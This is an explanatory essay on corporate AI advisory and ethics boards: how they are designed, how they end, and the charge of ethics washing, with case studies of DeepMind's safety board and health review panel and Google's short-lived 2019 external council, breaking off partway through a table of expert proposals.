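# Short-lived AI advisory boards and the oversight bodies that followed them

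## What an AI advisory body is and how its design can vary

An AI advisory body is a group that gives an organisation recommendations about artificial intelligence, which the organisation is free to reject. Companies, governments and the United Nations have set them up under names such as ethics board, advisory council or review panel. Some similar-looking bodies also have binding power, which is the authority, set by a charter, contract or law, to make decisions the organisation must follow. A veto is binding power to stop or delay a project or release. A body's charter is the written document that sets out its task, membership, powers and how it ends. A standing board has no planned end date and has rules for replacing its members.

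Several well-known boards did not last. Google closed an external council in 2019 about a week after announcing it, and nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022. A company can end an advisory board in a day, and most of what a failed board can teach beyond that is in the details of what went wrong. Two charters may look equally serious when announced, but only a dispute will show whether the company consults its board before a hard decision, and what the members do when it doesn't.

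### Where a board attaches to a company

Shareholders own a company, elect its directors, and can remove or sue them. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who works with the other executives to hire and manage everyone else. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the AI developer Anthropic's account of its own governance, all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. The general public has no role in this structure, and ethics boards are one attempt to make up for that.

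An ethics board can hold different positions in relation to a company. It might advise the directors, many of whom work part-time and depend on what management tells them. It might be a team or working group of employees below the executives. Or it might be a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company.

A safety committee consists of a company's own directors or executives, who review AI risks before or after a release. Its members have authority inside the firm, so they can act on what they find, but they still answer to its shareholders or chief executive. Outside reviewers, such as auditors, usually work under contract on a defined job. An external red team, for example, is a group of outside specialists that a company hires to look for dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards in a system. What happens to outside reviewers' findings depends on who hired them and who gets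 to read the report.

### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board*, an April 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sorts the decisions a company faces when designing a board into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper focuses on boards that reduce risks to society from advanced AI, especially from accidents and misuse, and gives less weight to a company's own exposure to lawsuits or bad press.

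**Responsibilities.** A board could advise directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships and fundraising. It could also oversee the release of models and the publication of research, help assess particular risks, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Members need little time or expertise to give broad advice, but it works only if the directors take risk seriously and are able to act. Work on a specific release happens closer to the point when the company can still prevent harm, but it takes far more expertise and time. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss. If a company already has internal auditors, who check whether its controls work, a board reviewing the same controls adds only another layer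 of review.

An advisory body's legal structure can place it outside the company or inside it. An external board is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but it is slower to get information and to learn how the firm works, and few companies want to give up that much control. An internal board knows whom to ask for information, but senior management can disband it at will, and its members have to criticise the people who employ them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, chose an elaborate external structure for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, who manage a separate company that contracts with the board's members.

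**Membership.** The directors can pick the first members themselves or appoint a formation committee that has the time and knowledge to do it. The company might also choose later members, or the existing board might elect them, which protects its independence. The boards that Schuett and colleagues listed ranged from eight members at Google to 22 at Meta. A larger board can take on more cases and include a wider range of backgrounds, but it has more trouble reaching agreement. On a small board, a single conflict of interest has a greater effect. Executives listen to senior people, but senior people have less time, and junior people often do the actual work. A company can use famous members in its publicity, while very controversial members may drive others away. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a serious reason to remove a member, and would never allow removal over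 the substance of a member's decisions.

Small differences in voting rules can affect how easily a board acts. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. A very high threshold makes the board more likely to do nothing, and a board that can meet only when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency on its own initiative.

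Advisory bodies also differ in whether their decisions bind the company. A contract can give an external board binding power, perhaps with a clause that lets the company's directors override it by an equally large majority. The board still cannot force compliance, and the worst legal result for a company that ignores it is liability under the contract. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board, Meta's, that could make binding decisions. A board without binding power can publish its advice, its members can threaten to resign, and employees or shareholders may take up its cause. These methods work only if people outside the board care enough to react. A body can also get its power from a shareholder's vote. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes a trust that holds a special class of shares with the right to elect some of Anthropic's directors.

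**Resources.** An advisory body may need money, information and outside expertise, and the company it watches is usually the easiest source of all three. Direct payment gives the company influence over the body. Payment in advance through a trust reduces that influence but doesn't remove it. Chu (2026) notes in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* that the Oversight Board's trust received $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, all from Meta.

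Access to information raises the same difficulty. A user who appeals to the Oversight Board fills in a form of at most 1,000 to 2,000 characters, with no attachments, and the board must get the other facts from Meta. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to ask for information, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may refuse, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit.

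### Four ways for a board to end

Funding also limits how long a board can last, whatever its charter provides. According to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, the Oversight Board is perpetual in theory, but is time-limited in practice because it probably depends on continued funding from Meta.

The simplest way for an advisory body to end is for its sponsor, the company or government that created it, to dissolve it. When Google closed its council, it said the council "can't function as we wanted", as quoted in the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019). A sponsor can also end a body with less publicity by no longer funding it.

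When members resign, the advisory body still exists, and the company can appoint new members or abandon it. Members who resign in protest usually give a reason, so their resignations leave a better record than most other ways a body can end.

An advisory body's end is harder to spot when the body is absorbed in a reorganisation. The company merges the unit the body was reviewing, or moves it to a parent firm, and the body is left with nothing to review or no one to report to. Nobody has to announce the ending, so its date may be uncertain.

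Planned expiry means that a charter or law set the body's end date from the start. European Union law has a similar arrangement for the bodies that settle disputes between users and online platforms. Their certification lasts five years, and a national regulator can renew it or revoke it early. Planned expiry is different from the end of a member's term. Members of the Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and the board continues after they leave.

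Real cases mix these forms. One of the eight members of Google's council had already quit when the company dissolved it. It is best to class such a case by who took the last step and to treat the earlier steps as possible causes. Reorganisation or expiry does not show that the body's advice was bad or unwelcome.

### Legitimacy and the charge of ethics washing

A company that can ignore or close an advisory board still has a reason to want one, because other people may accept the company's decisions more readily. Political theorists call this acceptance legitimacy. *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* uses a framework that Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt developed for the European Union. In that framework, input legitimacy depends on whether people can take part in making the rules they live under, and output legitimacy depends on whether the results work for them and fit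 their values. For an advisory body, input legitimacy can be defined more narrowly as acceptance based on who sits on the body and how the sponsor chose them, and output legitimacy as acceptance based on what the body visibly changes.

Facebook's preparations for the Oversight Board show how hard it is to achieve input legitimacy. The company held workshops for 650 people from 88 countries, and another 1,206 people answered an online questionnaire. Facebook had about 2.5 billion users, so there was fewer than one participant per million users. Haggart and Iglesias Keller call the board's claim to input legitimacy weak, partly because a private company set it up without democratic oversight.

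A change that followed one of the board's cases in 2021 is evidence of output legitimacy. The board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their posts after a government request made outside the legal process, and that it publish how many such requests it receives. Meta did so, after civil society groups had asked for this for years without success. Overall, though, by the board's own reporting, only 75 of its 266 recommendations from January 2021 to May 2023 showed any implementation. Chu also applies a stricter test of output legitimacy, whether the changes improved people's lives, and finds the answer unclear because the board does not track effects.

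Schmidt added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process in between, meaning how open it is and whether anyone has to answer for the result. A bad process can discredit both the members and their results, while a good one earns little credit. This matters for a new board, which has only its membership and procedures to recommend it. If the public rejects those in the first week, the board has no results to point to in its defence.

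Critics accuse companies of setting up AI advisory boards for the sake of their image, a practice they call ethics washing. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, defines the term as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. After Google closed its council, the AI researcher Ben Wagner used the term for an industry-wide trend and told reporters that ethics takes more than a board "without an institutional framework to provide for accountability". The charge has persisted, and Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, observes that most people now know the term.

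It can be a claim about a company's motive or about its conduct. It is almost impossible for outsiders to establish motive, and a company may want both good advice and good press. They can more easily check conduct, by asking whether the company brought its difficult decisions to the board while they were still open and whether any of them came out differently.

Advice can change products without binding power. One example is Meta's new notices to users, which the Oversight Board recommended and Meta was free to refuse. But the Board's rulings on individual posts do bind Meta, and Meta must respond publicly to each policy recommendation. The notices are therefore evidence that advice can work when the company must respond to it, and much weaker evidence for a panel whose reports stay private. Dismissing all such work would still be a mistake. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti,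 2020) argues that the condemnation of ethics washing has led to a habit of trivialising ethics and moral philosophy as a whole.

### Evidence that a failure shaped a later design

Showing that each new body's design fixed the fault that ended the previous body requires evidence. That evidence comes in three grades.

The strongest connection is documented influence, meaning a record, such as a statement by the designers, that an earlier failure shaped a later design. Schuett and colleagues cite the failures at Google and Axon as a reason to do more research on board design. Few such statements are clearer, but this one documents an influence on a paper, which no company has to follow. Designers' accounts of their own institutions are more relevant, though they should be read with some care. Morley and colleagues were Anthropic's outside counsel when it created its trust, so they know why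 the company wanted it but also have an interest in presenting it well.

Carry-over of people means that the same individuals took part in an earlier body and in the design of a later one. The Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified dispute bodies, started with a one-time grant from the Oversight Board's trust. Its chief executive used to run the Oversight Board's administration, and three of its non-executive directors are trustees of the Oversight Board. These people could clearly bring experience from the Oversight Board, but their roles alone don't show which parts of it they brought. The critics Chu cites worry that they brought Meta's way of thinking about content rules.

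The weakest grade of evidence is sequence alone, where a later design differs from an earlier failed one but nothing shows that the failure was the reason. This proves little, because boards differ in so many respects that almost any new one will avoid some fault of an earlier one. New laws, public pressure or more capable AI systems could have produced the change even if the earlier board had not collapsed.

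Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust into its investment documents in 2021, a year before most of Axon's advisory board resigned over a decision they could not stop. The resignations therefore cannot have prompted the original idea, although the trust can look like a response to them because it elects directors and Anthropic published its account of the finished version in 2023. Anthropic's stated reason for the trust is that AI may greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company and so no say in its choices. The resignations could have affected the revisions, which were still going on in 2022, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mention them.

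## DeepMind's safety board and health review panel, 2014 to 2021

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can match people at any intellectual task. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to an ethics and safety board, whose members DeepMind would not name. A second oversight body, a panel of nine outsiders, reviewed DeepMind's work with British hospitals from 2016 to 2018. The panel published two reports, and its members could speak freely to the press.

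The secret board had much more power on paper than the health review panel. Outsiders know about the board mostly from leaks and from interviews given years later, whereas anyone can read the panel's reports and DeepMind's replies. The panel's faults are therefore easier to see, but not necessarily more numerous.

### A condition of the sale

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, the founders insisted that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google, which had offered $650 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who was not in the negotiations, told The Guardian in early 2017 that, as far as he knew,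 Google's offer wasn't the best financially and DeepMind took it partly because of the promised board.

*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes the contract behind the promise, the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement. Senior barristers in London drafted it, and both sides signed it in the year before the purchase. It gave an Ethics Board binding control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. However, Hodson's source for these terms was one anonymous person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about them.

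As Hodson describes it, the board's power concerned a technology that nobody had built, so until somebody built it, the board could make no decisions that were binding on Google. Google could meanwhile use DeepMind's ordinary work, and in 2017 DeepMind billed other companies in the group £54 million for its services.

It is also unclear how independent the board was. The founders had asked for independent oversight of AGI, but a second source told Hodson that all three of them sat on the board, and Hassabis called it "an internal board". Outsiders may have filled the other seats.

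### Why the membership stayed secret

Google did not mention the board when it announced the purchase in January 2014. The public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. DeepMind's leaders later confirmed that it existed, but three years after the sale they still would not tell The Guardian who was on it or what it discussed.

Hassabis explained the board's silence once, in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He said the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but there was nothing major to announce because it dealt with confidential matters and its main purpose so far was educating its own members. A year later, a spokesperson added that experts from outside AI needed a lot of time to catch up with the field. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a well-known book on the dangers of AI, also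 defended the silence. He thought that a board concerned with long-term questions should above all be done well, even if slowly.

Keeping discussions confidential is a good reason to withhold a board's minutes, but a weaker reason to withhold its members' names. Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was public. Secrecy also weakened the threat of resignation, because outsiders can't notice a member leaving if they don't know who the members are.

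### The meeting at SpaceX

Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015. The board met in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, and Google's purchase had ended his stake. He was also quarrelling with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. At Musk's birthday party in July, Page had looked forward to humans merging with intelligent machines, and had called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. They stopped speaking soon afterwards, but met again at the board meeting.

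Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a meeting that reached no conclusions, among people whose interests clashed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Musk had been discussing a rival laboratory since May. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had written to him that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. On 24 June Altman sent a plan that named Musk as one of five people governing the new laboratory, and Musk replied "Agree on all". He therefore had a conflict of interest when he hosted DeepMind's safety board seven weeks later, because he had already agreed to help start a competitor. OpenAI announced itself that December.

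Hassabis made his remark about good progress five months after the meeting. If Mallaby's account of the meeting is right, the remark was generous, and no outsider could have questioned it. The board may have done more in those months, although neither Hodson nor Metz and colleagues describe a second meeting.

Mallaby also states that the SpaceX board partly inspired OpenAI's nonprofit form. The emails cast doubt on the simple version of this claim. Altman first suggested "some sort of nonprofit" on 25 May 2015, more than eleven weeks before the meeting, and in June he proposed that a foundation own the technology. In November Musk, who had taken part in DeepMind's board, wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better than a pure nonprofit.

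DeepMind's board may still have influenced OpenAI. Google had agreed to the board in early 2014, so OpenAI's founders could have had it in mind before it ever met, and a bad meeting could have hardened a plan they already had. Altman also proposed in November that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity, much like what the 2014 agreement reportedly did. But the emails from 2015 never mention DeepMind's ethics board. They show a wish to keep AI out of Google's sole control, which explains founding a competitor but only loosely explains making it a nonprofit. Musk was certainly involved in both bodies, but the documented influence rests on Mallaby's statement, and the dates rule out the meeting as the source of the idea.

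### Nine seats, and five years of talks

According to Mallaby, DeepMind wanted the replacement board to have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, the holding company of both Google and DeepMind, and three independents. If such a board voted by simple majority, each company's members would need two of the independents to reach five votes, so the independents would decide every vote on which the companies split. Much would then depend on who chose the independents and who could remove them.

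DeepMind was asking Alphabet to give up final control of a subsidiary it owned outright. The talks began in 2016 and lasted five years. DeepMind had some leverage, most of it informal. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to the parent company, and Google would rather have them work for a more independent DeepMind than lose them to a competitor. Successes such as AlphaGo brought the group good publicity, and Page, who by then ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to the pursuit of AGI. But DeepMind depended on its parent company for money. It lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone.

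The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called them off and that the proposed structure made little financial sense for Alphabet, given how much it had already invested. Hodson's figures fit this explanation, since Alphabet would have kept paying for a laboratory whose most valuable product it might not control. DeepMind had also lost its strongest supporter in Alphabet's leadership when Page stepped down as chief executive in December 2019. Google's own staff kept responsibility for oversight through bodies such as the Advanced Technology Review Council, a committee of senior executives.

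In Mallaby's account, Hassabis later came to think that governance structures do not deliver safety. He had tried harder than most to set one up, and the SpaceX meeting supports his view, because the founders got their contract and their board but the board settled nothing. The nine-seat board never existed, so it is not evidence either way. Hassabis also runs the laboratory that such a board would constrain, which is a reason to be careful with his conclusion. Informal leverage lasts only as long as the people who hold it stay in their jobs. In 2018, a reviewer with no stake in the talks had raised the same worry about a different part of DeepMind.

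### The health panel

The reviewer was Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired DeepMind's other oversight body, the Independent Review Panel. In July 2015 DeepMind had begun working with the Royal Free, a trust that runs hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). That autumn the Royal Free sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams, a phone app that warns doctors and nurses of acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning. In February 2016 Suleyman launched DeepMind Health, a division for this kind of work, and announced the panel at the same time.

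The dates suggest that the panel was not a response to concerns about the Royal Free data, although Research Professional News describes it as one. The criticism began with an article in New Scientist in April 2016, two months after the announcement, and DeepMind (2017) said that it had invited the reviewers long before any regulator or journalist complained. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a later review of the experience, Huppert writes that DeepMind did know its move into health care would attract criticism, because people would worry about Google getting even more data.

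The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) sets out the panel's terms. Suleyman chose all nine members himself, for their expertise and their reputation for speaking plainly, and none had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Eileen Burbidge, the chair of Tech City UK. They signed a short pledge instead of the usual non-disclosure agreement, though Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers "took a little more convincing". They elected their own chair, had their own secretariat, and could look at anything except confidential patient data. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say over its contents. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire experts of their choice and agreed to increase the budget when they spent £59,315.

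The panel used this money to commission work that a company would not normally publish. A security firm, First Base Technologies, spent two weeks examining the app, the servers, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its software. It found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity, and the panel put the full reports online. Huppert recalls that when he asked Microsoft Health whether it would allow the same, the company said there was no need because it knew its software was secure.

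The panel also paid the law firm Mills & Reeve for a legal opinion on the patient records. The firm concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, handling the records on the Royal Free's instructions, and that the Royal Free remained the data controller, responsible for whether their use was lawful. The firm found no evidence that DeepMind had broken a contract or breached confidence. Just before the panel's report came out, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law when it handed over the records for testing.

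medConfidential, which campaigns on the privacy of medical records, complained that the report answered "none of the obvious questions" about unlawful copying of data. This is fair as far as it goes. The panel had no role in reviewing the hospital, so it declined to comment on the thing that worried people most. But its lawyers had put the responsibility where the regulator then put it. The gap came from the panel's remit, since a company cannot give its reviewers authority over its customers.

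A second criticism was that the members did not know the business well enough. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reports that after the panel's press briefing, DeepMind had to clarify that Burbidge might have misspoken and that Streams used no AI. The panel's written report is correct on this point, so the slip is better evidence of one unpaid member's weak grasp of the detail than of a problem with the panel's findings.

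### What DeepMind accepted

DeepMind Health responded to each point of the 2017 report in *Independent Reviewers* (2017). A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked the results.

| Recommendation in 2017 | DeepMind Health's first answer | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all future contracts with public bodies | Agreed | Contracts with the Taunton and Yeovil hospitals were online |
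| Fix the security weaknesses | Agreed, while denying any real risk to data | The panel was satisfied and saw no need for a second audit |
| Consult the medical Royal Colleges and experts in introducing new tools | Agreed, and said it had already met many of the colleges | It had met several more professional bodies and research funders |
| Draw up a strategy for engaging the public | Agreed, and hired a patient advocate | The panel saw its biggest improvement here, but still no clear explanation of the link to Google |
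| Consider the effects on staff monitoring, lawsuits and workforce planning | Said Streams was no different from existing hospital systems | Much the same answer |
| Consider infection risks from phones on wards | Agreed it mattered, and pointed to existing guidance | Said it was for the hospitals to manage |
| Set fixed terms for reviewers and pay them | Agreed, at £6,157 a year | New terms and appointment rules in place |

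DeepMind gave way readily on openness, security and the panel's own terms, but resisted when the panel asked how Streams might affect working life in a hospital. Outsiders can easily check contracts and code audits, so the record of these is stronger than DeepMind's reports of its many meetings.

In its second report, the panel set out twelve principles for DeepMind Health and any other company in the field. They covered privacy, security, evidence, fair employment and reasonable profit, among other things, and went beyond legal requirements. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year.

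The panel then asked how DeepMind Health planned to make money, because people would otherwise suspect a hidden plan for their data. It noted that DeepMind had promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", while a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers thought the cloud was a sensible choice for security but wanted the promise stated in plain language. They also asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, or whether a new chief executive could drop them. They recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to keep its public commitments in force after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

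In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), Dominic King promised on DeepMind's behalf wider user testing, more attention to diversity and, at some later point, ideas about the business model. He also said that DeepMind would clarify the legal framework of its hospital partnerships and keep publishing the contracts. Those contracts limited what anyone could do with patient data but did not keep DeepMind Health separate from Google, and King offered no other way to do so. At the time, DeepMind was privately asking Alphabet for a similar separation on a larger scale.

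### How the panel ended

In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced on 13 November that the Streams team would join Google, which they said would help the app reach more patients. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not allow Google to use the data for its other products.

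BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes an explanation that the panel had been a structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity", and that the unit was now going to be part of something global. The reorganisation left the panel with nothing to review, so Google did not have to dismiss the reviewers or reject any of their findings. Google could still have moved the reviewers along with the team. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, from April 2019, says that Google had talked in 2018 about restructuring the group.

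Engadget was summarising a Wall Street Journal report that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Huppert's review supports the first complaint. The reviewers had a right to be told about DeepMind Health, but nobody could tell them what was happening at Alphabet because they had not signed the confidentiality agreements required there. Without those agreements the panel was free to speak, which made it credible, but it had no access to the level at which Google decided its future.

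The members disagreed about the panel's power. Several people told Hodson that Mike Bracken, one of the original nine, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had reportedly asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Huppert replied that members who could speak openly provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected. He is more cautious in his later review. He thinks the panel had too little time and too low a profile for people to get used to relying on it, and that journalists, used to sanitised reports, took its frank criticisms as hints of something worse. Seats on DeepMind's board would probably not have kept Streams out of Google, because DeepMind had only one shareholder.

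The panel had become slightly less independent by the end. Under the rules it agreed with DeepMind in its second year, the chair and a company representative nominated new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Three new members had just joined on these terms when Google took over Streams. DeepMind's health research went back to the main company, and the applied work became part of Google Health. Huppert writes that neither group has used an equivalent panel since.

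## Google's external advisory council of 2019 and the internal committees that outlived it

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019, four months after its takeover of the Streams app left DeepMind's health panel with nothing to review. The council's eight outside members were to advise on AI across the whole company. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, introduced it at a conference in San Francisco. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before its members had met.

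The idea for the council went back to a 2018 protest by thousands of Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to supply the US Air Force with AI for analysing drone images. Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, promising among other things to avoid creating bias, test systems for safety and be accountable to people. It also revealed that year that it was planning an external advisory group, according to 9to5Google (2019).

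### A council without a veto

Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) described a council that would consider difficult questions under the AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and its first members would serve for that year only.

Five of the council's eight members were academics. Alessandro Acquisti studied the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon University, Bubacarr Bah was a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa, and De Kai worked on language technology at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Joanna Bryson, of the University of Bath, had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996, and Luciano Floridi was a philosopher at Oxford. The other three were William Burns, a former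 US deputy secretary of state who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank; and Dyan Gibbens, who ran Trumbull, a start-up that worked on automation for the energy and defence industries.

Walker told the conference that the council could not veto projects. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019), members would review Google's projects and plans and write reports to help determine whether any of them broke the AI Principles. Walker said these reports "will help keep us honest". In its announcement, Google promised only to publish a report "summarizing the discussions". It did not promise ATEAC the control over its own reports that DeepMind's health panel had, so it is unclear how critical the published report would have been.

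It is also unclear how much say the council would have had in what it discussed. NDTV's *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* quotes Walker as wanting to "see what agenda they want to set", but Google had already planned a full day on face recognition for the first meeting.

Walker had attended the 2015 meeting at SpaceX of DeepMind's safety board, another of Google's outside bodies, but there is no evidence that what he saw there affected ATEAC. The two designs had little in common, since ATEAC, unlike the secret DeepMind board, had publicly named members and no binding power.

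### Nine days

Criticism of Gibbens and James began on the day of the launch. Gibbens had managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, an Air Force drone, and Google's employees had protested about drones the year before. She had also started a foundation for digital ethics and human-centred AI in 2018, but critics paid more attention to her company. James led an organisation that opposed limits on carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against protecting LGBTQ rights.

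Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He declined to explain further.

On 1 April, a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published an open letter asking Google to remove James. By 5.30 pm Eastern time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of employee signatures later reached 2,476, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) reports that the organisers also counted more than 300 supporters from industry, universities and civil society.

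Three days after the letter appeared, Google added a note to its original announcement saying that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board", and that it would find different ways of getting outside opinions. Google blamed "the current environment" and did not mention James, the member the employees had asked it to replace.

### The argument over James

The first of the employees' two main arguments was that a seat on the council was an honour as well as a job. In a passage of their letter that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, they wrote that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that those views deserve a place in its decisions. They cited several of her tweets, including one against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity.

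Their second argument was that the harms of AI follow older patterns of discrimination, so representatives of vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails for exactly the people whom the Heritage Foundation's policies already aim to harm. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt (*Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, 2019) that staff had been asking the company to include marginalised people in its discussions of AI, and that it had done the opposite.

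The second argument seems stronger. A company can ask people for advice without adopting all their opinions, and it would be odd to want advisers who agree about everything. But Google had only eight seats to fill, and it gave one to an opponent of trans people's legal protections and none to any organisation that represented trans people.

Google said little in public to defend its choice of James, and it did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Its best-known defence, that she was there for "diversity of thought", comes from the employees' letter. The letter attributes the phrase to the person who took credit for appointing her and calls it a misuse of the language of diversity.

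James (2019) defended herself a week after the cancellation in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, first published in The Washington Post. She wrote that she had hoped to contribute a conservative view and to test her thinking on people who might disagree. She found it odd that anyone would call a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation a bigot. At twelve she had been one of two dozen black children to integrate a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins. She didn't dispute the policy positions that the letter objected to, but complained that the other members had lost the chance to question her about them. She thought they would have understood one another better afterwards.

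James also said that she found the invitation reassuring, because the Heritage Foundation relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach people and worried about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. After the cancellation she asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". Her question implied a motive close to the one some critics had suspected. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have created the council partly to appease its critics on the right. However, James could say only how she understood the invitation, and Google has never confirmed such a motive.

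### What Bryson thought was lost

*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, by council member Bryson, gives the fullest account of what Google wanted from the council. To find out whether its loss mattered, Bryson asked Google's staff who they thought she was and what they thought she could have done. They told her they had looked for people who knew things Google did not, came from a broad range of backgrounds, and would say exactly what they thought. The members also had to be able to listen, change their minds and treat each other with respect. Nobody was there to represent a particular group.

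At the first meeting, the council's members were to "stress test" a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. Google had set aside a day for this, at least a quarter of the time it expected from them all year. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered software that learns about people from other signals, such as their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, or how they use a pen on a tablet.

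Her argument that the cancellation left people less safe is roughly that technology companies have to act on what they know before the law catches up, so a company's internal policy is part of everybody's protection. Blunt outsiders with different knowledge would probably have found gaps in Google's policy. Without them, Google presumably still had those gaps, which would also harm the vulnerable groups that the council's critics were defending.

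Bryson's case is weakest on whether Google would have changed anything in response. She thought the members might even have agreed on a recommendation, but she admits that nobody will ever know, and Google never meant them to control its decisions. The company had also decided in 2018, without any outside council, not to sell general-purpose face recognition, so less depended on this particular policy. It could also still have hired the same people to spend a day on the draft. Bryson's case is stronger as an argument for having outsiders examine a policy before it takes effect, which doesn't require a famous council.

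She also objected to calling ATEAC an ethics board. She saw it as a group of people who thought differently from Google, not all of whom needed to know about ethics, machine learning or law. This distinction explains much of the disagreement about James. A seat on the council was a mark of approval if the council was a moral authority, but if it was a testing panel, James belonged there as long as she noticed things that others missed. Google had encouraged both readings by describing its principles as an "ethical charter" and then recruiting people to criticise how it applied them.

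### What other experts would have changed

For *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked more than a dozen researchers and campaigners what had gone wrong and what Google should do next. Most of their proposals fall under six design choices.

| Design choice | What ATEAC had | What the experts proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | No published criteria | Publish the criteria (Rashida Richardson, AI Now Institute; Irina Raicu, Santa Clara University) and tell members who else is joining (Ellen Pao, Project Include) |
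| Expertise | One philosopher among eight members | Put trained ethicists at the core (Patrick Lin, Cal Poly) |
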